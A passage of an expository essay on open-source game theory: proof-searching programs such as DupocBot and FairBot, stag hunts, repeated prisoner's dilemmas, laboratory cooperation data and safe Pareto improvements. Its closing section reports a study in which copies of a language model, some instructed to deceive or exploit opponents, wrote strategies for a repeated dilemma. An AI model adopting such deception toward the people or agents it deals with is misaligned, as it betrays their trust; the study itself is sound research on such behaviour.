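| Pairs in which both cooperate | 12 | 12 |
| Of these, equilibria | 1 | 12 |
| Other pure equilibria | 1 | 1 |

These counts depend on which programs the players may submit. If they could submit only always-hare, OBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, two CupodBots would be an equilibrium of the stag hunt, because none of the four earns more than 3 against CupodBot. But two DupocBots remain an equilibrium in both games whatever programs the players add, because no program can exploit DupocBot.

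### What reading the code is worth

Always-stag shares a stag with five of the eight opponents and gets nothing from the other three, so it averages 2.5. DupocBot shares a stag with only three opponents but averages 3.375, and always-hare gets 3 from every opponent.

Reading code protects DupocBot's author from hunting alone while still letting her share some stags, but it doesn't get her more stags than always hunting stag would. Compared with always-stag, DupocBot earns 3 more against each of always-hare, DBot and EBot, and 1 less against each of OBot and CupodBot. Always-stag would therefore be the better choice only if OBot and CupodBot together were more than three times as likely to be the opponent as the other three together.

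DupocBot also misses chances for both players to hunt stag. OBot would have hunted stag with always-stag but hunts hare with DupocBot. DBot, EBot and CupodBot hunt stag with DupocBot, but DupocBot finds no proof that they will, so it hunts hare. If DupocBot's author had known each opponent in advance and picked the best program against it, she would have averaged 3.875.

In the prisoner's dilemma, DupocBot does best in those meetings with DBot, EBot and CupodBot. Failing to find a proof earns it 3 points in each, for 9 of the 15 points it earns across all eight opponents. In the stag hunt, the same failure loses its author 1 point in each of these meetings, though DupocBot ranks first in both games.

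Some ways of using the other program's code are worse than ignoring it. In the stag hunt, DBot and EBot average less than either always-stag or always-hare. DBot hunts stag alone against five opponents because it checks only what they do against DefectBot. For example, always-hare and DupocBot both hunt hare against DefectBot, so DBot hunts stag when it plays them, even though they also hunt hare against DBot.

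### The two starred pairs

DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot defects against DefectBot. EBot relies on the same fact, and also on DupocBot's cooperation with CooperateBot. To cooperate with either of them, DupocBot would therefore have to prove, within the limit on its own proof search, that its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates will fail.

As with the limited version of PrudentBot, this depends on how hard it is for arithmetic to rule out short contradictions. For any particular n, arithmetic can prove the statement "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction" by checking every text of up to n symbols, but the resulting proof would be enormous. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák 2016) reviews what is known about shorter proofs. Harvey Friedman showed that the length must be at least n raised to some fixed positive power. Peano arithmetic has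 proofs of length at most a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

DupocBot needs a more precise argument, because a proof of length k² would be far too long for a search limited to k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show that if DupocBot could prove that DBot cooperates, then a proof of about k symbols in arithmetic could rule out contradictions of up to about k symbols. Nobody knows whether such short proofs exist. The tables assume that DupocBot's search fails.

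If the searches succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate with both DBot and EBot. In the stag hunt, this would raise the number of cooperative equilibria from 12 to 14 and DupocBot's average from 3.375 to 3.625. In the dilemma, DupocBot would no longer exploit the two programs, and its average would fall from 1.875 to 1.625, the same as TitForTatBot's. DupocBot's pairs with DBot and EBot still wouldn't be equilibria, because OBot can get 3 from either DBot or EBot, so the dilemma would have the same two pure equilibria as before.

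### Choosing programs at random

Players can also choose a program at random, with fixed probabilities. Duclaux and colleagues found 21 "extreme" equilibria of the dilemma (the corner points of the full set of equilibria), which fall into three groups.

| Extreme equilibria | Programs the players use | Chance that both cooperate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 1 | 2 |
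| 1 | CooperateBot, OBot and EBot | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| 4 | DefectBot, alone or mixed with OBot | 0 | 0 |

In one of the cooperative equilibria, each player submits CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and DupocBot with probability 1/3. A player who switched to DefectBot would get 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DupocBot, for an average of 2. She already gets 2, so she has no reason to switch. If CooperateBot were any more likely, DefectBot would do better.

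OBot limits the use of TitForTatBot in the same way, since it scores 3 against TitForTatBot and 0 against DupocBot. In every fully cooperative equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. No other program is necessary. In the stag hunt, DupocBot isn't necessary either, because both players can submit always-stag.

With a different list of nine programs, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* also found many cooperative equilibria that the ordinary prisoner's dilemma doesn't have.

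### Which programs spread

In Duclaux and colleagues' population simulations of the dilemma with fully visible code, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation.

| Programs left at the end | Populations |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot | 955 |
| DupocBot and TitForTatBot | 30 |
| DupocBot only | 8 |
| CooperateBot and DupocBot | 7 |

DupocBot survived every time, with a final share between 15% and 100%. The survivors all cooperate with each other, so none of them had an advantage once the rest had disappeared. But without DupocBot, cooperation would be vulnerable, because DefectBot, DBot and EBot can each spread among CooperateBots, and OBot can spread among TitForTatBots.

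Critch and colleagues left open the question of when a population containing DupocBots will evolve until every program rewards cooperation that is easy to verify. In these simulations, the populations became fully cooperative, but most kept TitForTatBot, which doesn't always reward such cooperation. It defects against EBot, even though a short simulation is enough to show that EBot cooperates with it.

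Changing the list of programs had a small effect. Without CupodBot, every population still ended up cooperating. Duclaux and colleagues also added two "trolls", each of which cooperates with everyone except one target. One defects against DupocBot but cooperates with DefectBot, so it helps defectors. With the trolls included, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation, and most of the others were still almost entirely defecting at the end of a very long run. Adding two more proof-searching programs brought the figure back to 100%.

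Assuming the starred pairs cooperate, 95.9% of populations with the original eight programs reached full cooperation. The rest were still defecting when the simulation ended, although DupocBot could grow in them very slowly.

Duclaux and colleagues didn't run these simulations for the stag hunt, but the payoffs give some idea of what to expect. A few always-stag programs couldn't spread among always-hares, because they would nearly always hunt alone. A few DupocBots could, because they would earn 3 from always-hare and 4 from each other. Once all the programs in a population hunted stag with each other, no newcomer could earn more than they did. Finding out how often populations reach that point would take a simulation.

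### Learning by small steps

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) did test learning in both games, using a much simpler kind of readable program. Each player chooses a number between −5 and 5. A higher number makes her own program more likely to cooperate. It also makes her partner's program more likely to cooperate, by an amount that depends on a setting called the coupling. At a coupling of 0, neither program responds to the other player's number. Each player repeatedly adjusts her number in whichever direction raises her own payoff.

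Suppose both programs start out about equally likely to cooperate or defect. Todorov and colleagues prove that the players then move toward cooperation if the coupling is greater than

(T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S),

provided the bottom of the fraction is positive. The top is positive exactly when hare is risk-dominant. In the stag hunt they tested, with payoffs of R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, neither move is risk-dominant, and the threshold is 0. They say that cooperation is already attractive in the stag hunt without any coupling, but this isn't true of every stag hunt. For the standard payoffs of 4, 3, 3 and 0, the formula gives 1/2.

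That is higher than the 1/3 it gives for the dilemma the eight programs played. At even odds, a player in either game lowers her average payoff by 1 if she switches from defecting to cooperating. If her partner makes the same switch, she gains 3 on average in the dilemma but only 2 in the stag hunt. Her partner's response therefore has to be stronger in the stag hunt to make up for her loss.

The starting point also matters in the stag hunt. With no coupling, two players who both start with more than a 3/4 chance of hunting stag will learn to hunt it more often. In the prisoner's dilemma, players with no coupling learn to defect wherever they start.

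Learning to cooperate also doesn't guarantee an equilibrium in the dilemma. Todorov and colleagues tried a coupling of 0.7 with payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which give a threshold of 3/7. Players who start near even odds move toward cooperation. But once both reach the highest number, either could gain about 1 by jumping to a much lower one. A player who moves only in small steps may never discover this. In the standard stag hunt, no such jump would increase a player's payoff.

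## A repeated prisoner's dilemma, and several stags to choose from

Skyrms argues that a situation that looks like a prisoner's dilemma can turn out to be a stag hunt if the players expect to deal with each other again. The researcher Abram Demski (2020), in *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, makes a broader claim. Demski lists four features that can make a dilemma more like a stag hunt:

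- The players meet repeatedly.
- Other people hear how a player behaved and reward or punish her for it.
- The players can sign enforceable contracts.
- The players know a lot about how the others think, or can even read their source code.

Each of these lets a player make her cooperation depend on her partner's, which she can't do if she has to pick a single move without knowing his. Unlike altruism or a sense of fairness, they don't change how much she cares about what happens to him, so the payoffs of a single encounter can still be those of a true prisoner's dilemma.

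Skyrms finds the argument in Hobbes's reply to a character called the Foole, who thinks it can be reasonable to break a covenant. Hobbes answers that people who unite for their defense won't knowingly accept anyone who says so. On Skyrms's reading, the Foole reasons correctly about the wrong game, because he leaves out the future.

### Adding a chance of another round

Suppose two players play a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and after each round there is a 90% chance of another. The game then lasts ten rounds on average. Each player chooses between always defecting and tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

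Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and get 3 × 10 = 30 each. Two players who always defect get 10 each. If one player always defects and the other plays tit for tat, the defector gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + 9 = 14. The tit-for-tat player gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 9.

| | Other plays tit for tat | Other always defects |
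|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| **Always defect** | 14, 14 − 5 = 9 | 10, 10 |

In a mixed pair, the tit-for-tat player's total is 5 lower than the defector's because their payoffs differ only in the first round.

A player whose partner plays tit for tat should do the same, since 30 is more than 14. If her partner always defects, she should defect too, since 10 is more than 9. The repeated game is therefore a stag hunt, with R = 30, T = 14, P = 10 and S = 9. Playing tit for tat risks a loss of 1 for a possible gain of 16, so p* = 1/(16 + 1) = 1/17. She should play tit for tat if she thinks there is more than about a 6% chance that her partner will.

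The threshold depends heavily on how likely another round is.

| Chance of another round | T, R, P, S for the whole game | Game | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 6, 6, 2, 1 | On the border | Certainty, and even then a tie |
| 0.6 | 6.5, 7.5, 2.5, 1.5 | Stag hunt | 1/2 |
| 0.75 | 8, 12, 4, 3 | Stag hunt | 1/5 |
| 0.9 | 14, 30, 10, 9 | Stag hunt | 1/17 |

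In general, the repeated game is a stag hunt when the chance of another round is above (T − R)/(T − P), where T, R, P and S are the payoffs of a single round. Tit for tat is risk-dominant when that chance is above (T − R + P − S)/(T − S). With the payoffs used here, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 0.6.

Skyrms's own example has T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, with a 60% chance of another round. The conditional strategy is a "trigger", which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Over the whole repeated game, two trigger players expect 7.5 each, and the other expected payoffs are T = 7, P = 5 and S = 4. Trigger is then the better choice only if a player is more than 2/3 sure that her partner will play it too, so a cautious player will still defect. Skyrms concludes that repetition has turned the problem of cooperation into the stag hunt's problem of trust, rather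 than solving it.

One reader of Demski's essay objected that the argument fails if the players know when the game will end. Both will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The reader added that a known upper limit on the number of rounds is enough, and that people have such a limit because they know they will die. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, replied that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the number of rounds is uncertain, for example when each round has a fixed chance of being followed by another. In a long game of known length, cooperation is still close to an equilibrium, because a player gains little by abandoning it. If the game above lasts exactly ten rounds, the best reply to tit for tat is to defect only in the last round, which raises a player's total from 30 to 32.

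### How well the threshold predicts cooperation

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled laboratory data on 2,415 people from 15 papers. In most of the experiments, the game ended after a random number of rounds, and a few used one-round games for comparison. Participants played the whole game several times, usually with different partners, so they could learn from experience. The table shows how often they cooperated in the first round.

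| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not risk-dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation is risk-dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Whether cooperation was risk-dominant mattered more once people had experience. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as they do in one-round dilemmas. These results count against the assumption, which economists often make, that players will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it.

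Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, found a similar pattern in 161 sessions, many of them from the same experiments. Average cooperation over all rounds was 10.5% when mutual cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium, 18.6% when it could but wasn't risk-dominant, and 53.6% when it was risk-dominant.

Even when cooperation is risk dominant, most people may not cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette compare two games with a 7/8 chance of another round. In one, p* was about 0.05, and 86% of experienced players cooperated in the first round. In the other, a player who cooperated alone lost much more, which raised p* to 0.35, and only about a third cooperated. High cooperation therefore seems to require a p* well below 1/2.

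The calculation of p* assumes that players consider only two strategies, although a repeated game allows infinitely many. This simplification is reasonable. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that most of the strategies people use are always defecting, tit for tat or the trigger strategy. Tit for tat and the trigger strategy earn the same against each other and against a constant defector, so p* is the same whichever of the two a player considers.

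People also learn from how their partners behave. If a participant's last partner cooperated in the first round, she was 12 percentage points more likely to start the next game by cooperating, even though she usually had a new partner. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder built a model in which people repeat opening moves that have worked well for them. It predicted average cooperation in new sessions at least as well as more complicated methods. But when the chance of another round is close to the threshold for risk dominance, small random differences early on can lead similar groups to very different results. In some of these cases, simulated cooperation still ranged from 0% to 79% after 10,000 repeated games.

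*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) tested the threshold with groups of up to four that succeeded only if everyone cooperated. As in Sen's assurance problem, larger groups need more trust in each member. The researchers calculated how much more by assuming that each player judges the others independently. The calculation predicted how much people cooperated over the course of the game, but not how often they cooperated at the start.

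The researchers also let some groups chat before playing. In a version of the game where fewer than 1% of people had cooperated at first, chatting raised the figure to 95%. But chatting had no effect when the chance of another round was lowered until cooperation was only barely an equilibrium. Talking seems to help players trust each other in a repeated game that is clearly a stag hunt, but it can't make up for too low a chance of another round.

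### FairBot or always-defect

A player using tit for tat has to risk one round of cooperation to find out what its partner does, but a program that reads its partner's code can avoid that risk. Suppose the players face a dilemma with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 only once, and each submits either FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, or a program that always defects.

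| | Other submits FairBot | Other submits always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Always-defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Two FairBots get R each, and every other pair gets P each. This is like a stag hunt in which a hunter who sees that her partner hasn't come can catch a hare instead. It isn't strictly a stag hunt, because a player who submits FairBot alone still gets P. Her threshold p* is zero, so FairBot is the better choice if there is any chance that her partner will submit it too.

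An enforceable contract can have the same effect if it commits the players to cooperate only once both have signed, because someone who signs alone can still defect and get 1. In either case, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, since a player who expects her partner to defect gains nothing by submitting FairBot or signing, though she loses nothing either.

The table leaves out programs such as CooperateBot, against which always-defect would do better than FairBot. Similarly, the repeated game looks like a stag hunt only when each player chooses between a conditional strategy and constant defection.

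### More than one stag

Demski also claims that real stag hunts usually offer several stags, and the hunters disagree about which is best. Demski's example is a "Schelling pub game", in which Alice and Bob want to meet at a pub but can't agree in advance on which one. Alice prefers the Xavier and Bob prefers the Yggdrasil. The first number in each pair is Alice's payoff.

| | Bob goes to the Xavier | Bob goes to the Yggdrasil |
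|---|---|---|
| **Alice goes to the Xavier** | 20, 10 | 2, 2 |
| **Alice goes to the Yggdrasil** | 1, 1 | 10, 20 |

Meeting at either pub is an equilibrium, and neither is better for both of them, so the difficulty is choosing between the two. Alice should go to the Xavier unless she is more than 19/27, or about 70%, sure that Bob will go to the Yggdrasil. Bob should make the corresponding calculation about her. If each thinks the other is equally likely to go to either pub, they go to their own favorites and get 2 each.

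A result called the folk theorem shows that repeated games have this problem. If players care enough about the future, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as it gives each player more than she could guarantee herself. In the repeated 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma, that means an average of more than 1 a round. A player can enforce a pattern by threatening to defect forever if her partner departs from it.

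| Pattern | Alice's average per round | Bob's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Alice defects one round in three, Bob never | 3.67 | 2 |
| Bob defects one round in three, Alice never | 2 | 3.67 |
| Both cooperate one round in ten | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Suppose Alice insists on the pattern that favors her and Bob insists on the one that favors him. Each will treat the other's behavior as a violation, and they will end up defecting forever, with a payoff of 1 each per round. Either could have gotten 2 per round by accepting the other's pattern. But if these two patterns are the only options, Alice should insist on hers unless she is more than 73% sure that Bob will insist on his.

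In this dilemma, the players could avoid the quarrel by always cooperating, which is the obvious fair arrangement. But Demski points out that real situations are rarely so symmetric, and people may disagree about what is fair. Demski therefore sees most collective action problems as bargaining problems. Once people agree on a solution, even weak social pressure may be enough to enforce it.

Less severe threats leave more room for bargaining. Players have no reason to punish a partner for cooperating more often than agreed, so two players who start from a poor arrangement can move to better ones. But a player who accepts every improvement may end up with a bad deal, since her partner can offer her just slightly more than she has now. If she holds out for more, they may not improve their arrangement at all. Demski recommends a compromise in which players partly cooperate with offers they consider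 somewhat unfair. They then lose some of the possible gains, but they lose less if their ideas of fairness are more similar.

Boczoń and colleagues' experiments include a case of this kind. In one version, a group of four succeeded if any two members cooperated. Although only half the group had to cooperate, people cooperated less often than in pairs that needed both members, because everyone preferred to let two of the others do it.

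### Why "rabbit" is the default

Raymond Arnold argues in *The Schelling Choice is “Rabbit”, not “Stag”* that people should usually expect each other to choose the safe option, or "rabbit". Someone who sees a way to solve a shared problem may start working on it and expect others to join in. When they don't, as often happens, she feels betrayed, although they never agreed to anything. Arnold thinks the others' choice is often reasonable. Before a group can hunt a stag, its members have to know that the project is worthwhile and that everyone else is committed, and somebody has to do the work of establishing this.

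The players may not agree on what the stag is. Arnold found the weekly strategy discussions at his office too meandering, and tried to discourage digressions by opening a laptop and ignoring the conversation. A colleague later explained that he needed the digressions to think. Arnold had considered some of the meetings successful because they produced documents full of ideas, but the colleague had found those same meetings mediocre because they hadn't led to firm decisions.

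One of Arnold's suggestions is to ask people to commit to a project in advance and go ahead only if enough of them do. Like a contract that needs both signatures, this makes it safer to volunteer, but it doesn't settle which project to propose.

### Five textbook dilemmas

A reader tested Demski's claims on five examples from Wikipedia's article on the prisoner's dilemma. The reader thought the pub game better described climate negotiations, personal relationships and the nuclear arms race. Countries negotiating over the climate, for instance, meet repeatedly, and the wording of an agreement can shift the burden from some countries to others.

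Doping in sport was harder to classify. An individual athlete faces something like a prisoner's dilemma in which an authority punishes defectors, but the sports bodies that set the rules have to bargain over matters such as medical exemptions. The reader eventually counted doping in Demski's favor, which made the score four out of five.

The exception was advertising, where two rival companies might both save money by advertising less. The law generally forbids them to collude, so the reader concluded that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. But the companies compete repeatedly, so by Skyrms's argument they could be in a stag hunt and stuck hunting hare. A better equilibrium may exist, and the companies may have trouble reaching it because they can't talk.

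The reader also noted that people can create repetition by dividing a task into steps. Two countries that would never give up all their weapons at once might each dismantle a few, check that the other has done the same, and continue. A country cheated at the first step loses only a small part of its arsenal.

None of this helps in a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once, between players who can't read each other's code or make binding agreements. Yudkowsky's paperclip example is one of these, so it remains a prisoner's dilemma. Demski's claim is only about most apparent dilemmas, and five examples judged by one reader can't establish how many that is.

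### Different programs with the same aim

Players who submit programs might also fail to cooperate because they chose different methods of cooperating. This happens with CliqueBot, which defects against everything except an exact copy of itself. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* finds that more flexible programs mostly don't have this weakness.

The note considers FairBot, PrudentBot, GroundedFairBot and CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's cooperation. The four programs cooperate in every pairing, provided that PrudentBot uses the looser test that lets it cooperate with GroundedFairBot. Each pairing is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

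CIMCIC's cooperation with GroundedFairBot is particularly easy to prove. GroundedFairBot either cooperates outright or copies the other program's move. So if CIMCIC cooperates, GroundedFairBot does too. CIMCIC searches for a proof of this implication, finds one, and cooperates.

These results assume no limit on the length of proofs. They are still encouraging, because two programmers don't have to agree on a method in advance. But all four programs aim for the same outcome, mutual cooperation. Programs whose authors want different outcomes can read each other perfectly and still fail to coordinate.

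### Programs that can't agree on a time

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two people have AI assistants schedule a meeting for them. The two people meet only if both assistants choose the same slot.

| What the assistants choose | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
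| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

The first player might expect the second to submit a program that chooses slot 2 unless the other program always chooses slot 1, in which case it also chooses slot 1. Her best reply is then a program that always chooses slot 1. If he makes the same kind of guess about her, he submits one that always chooses slot 2. The programs choose different slots, and each player gets 0. Being able to read each other's code doesn't help, because both programs are written to choose the same slot whatever the other's code says.

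DiGiovanni and colleagues' remedy is a program that can renegotiate. It has a default program and a rule for replacing bad outcomes, and works like this:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both programs' rules replace that outcome with the same better one, it plays its part in the better outcome. Otherwise, it keeps to the move its default would have made.

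For example, both players could use slot 3 whenever their defaults would fail to meet. They would then get 1 each instead of 0, and their defaults could still demand their favorite slots. This is a "safe Pareto improvement", an idea that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced. It is safe because nobody ends up worse off than under the defaults, whatever those would have done. Similarly, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could agree to a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as a war would.

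DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that being willing to renegotiate doesn't lower a player's expected payoff if she is certain that the other program won't punish her for it. But the players still have to choose the same replacement. If one wants to replace failures with slot 1 and the other with slot 2, they have only moved their disagreement to a later stage.

To reduce this problem, each program can name a set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, the programs use a shared rule to choose an outcome from the overlap. A program can also decide what to accept after seeing what the other would accept. The first player's program could then accept slot 3 when the alternative is not meeting, and still get slot 1 with a partner who would accept it.

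Under similar assumptions about punishment, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players always have a reason to accept enough outcomes to guarantee each player at least what she would get from the efficient outcome she likes least. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. In the scheduling game, this minimum is 1. The paper also shows that no higher minimum is guaranteed in general. Tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2 would give each player 2 on average, so the guarantee may secure only half of what they could have had.

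With three players, two can also team up against the third. Mennen (2017), in *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, imagines three pirates dividing ten gold coins. Each proposes a division, and if two proposals match, they adopt that division. If none match, they get nothing. Whatever the pirates do, some pair could gain by agreeing to split the third pirate's share. Mennen shows that this remains true when the pirates submit programs that search for proofs about each other.

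### Language models that write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, combined repetition with readable code by having language models write programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0.

The researchers first tested whether models could understand such programs. Each model read the code of 239 strategies and predicted whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and the strategies' names, and 84% of the time when they also replaced all the variable names with meaningless text.

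In the main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi K2 each wrote a program, and the programs played ten rounds of the dilemma. The models then saw each other's code and the results, and wrote new programs. They did this ten times in each run. The researchers told some copies only to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped.

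The programs made the most use of their opponents' code in the first of these ten games. After that, they relied more on how the opponent had played, and the models settled on simple variants of tit for tat. Even so, about 90% of the later programs showed some sign that the model had responded to its opponent's previous program. It was apparently easier for the models to study the code between games than to write programs that studied it during play.

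Deceptive models didn't do much better than their opponents, and all three types generally earned the most against cooperative models. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used these payoffs to simulate populations in which more successful types became more common. Populations of cooperative models and populations of deceptive models were both stable. The payoffs between these two types therefore seem to form a stag hunt, in which a model earns more by being the same type as its opponent, but both types earn more against cooperators.

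The result didn't hold in a second game, in which players moved around a grid collecting coins and could take their opponent's coins. There, models that maximized their payoff took over the population from every starting point. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that tit for tat is easy to write for the prisoner's dilemma, while a comparable strategy for the coin game also has to keep track of positions and movements. The models' training data probably also included a lot of writing about tit for tat, so their success with it may be weak evidence of how they would do in games that nobody has analyzed.
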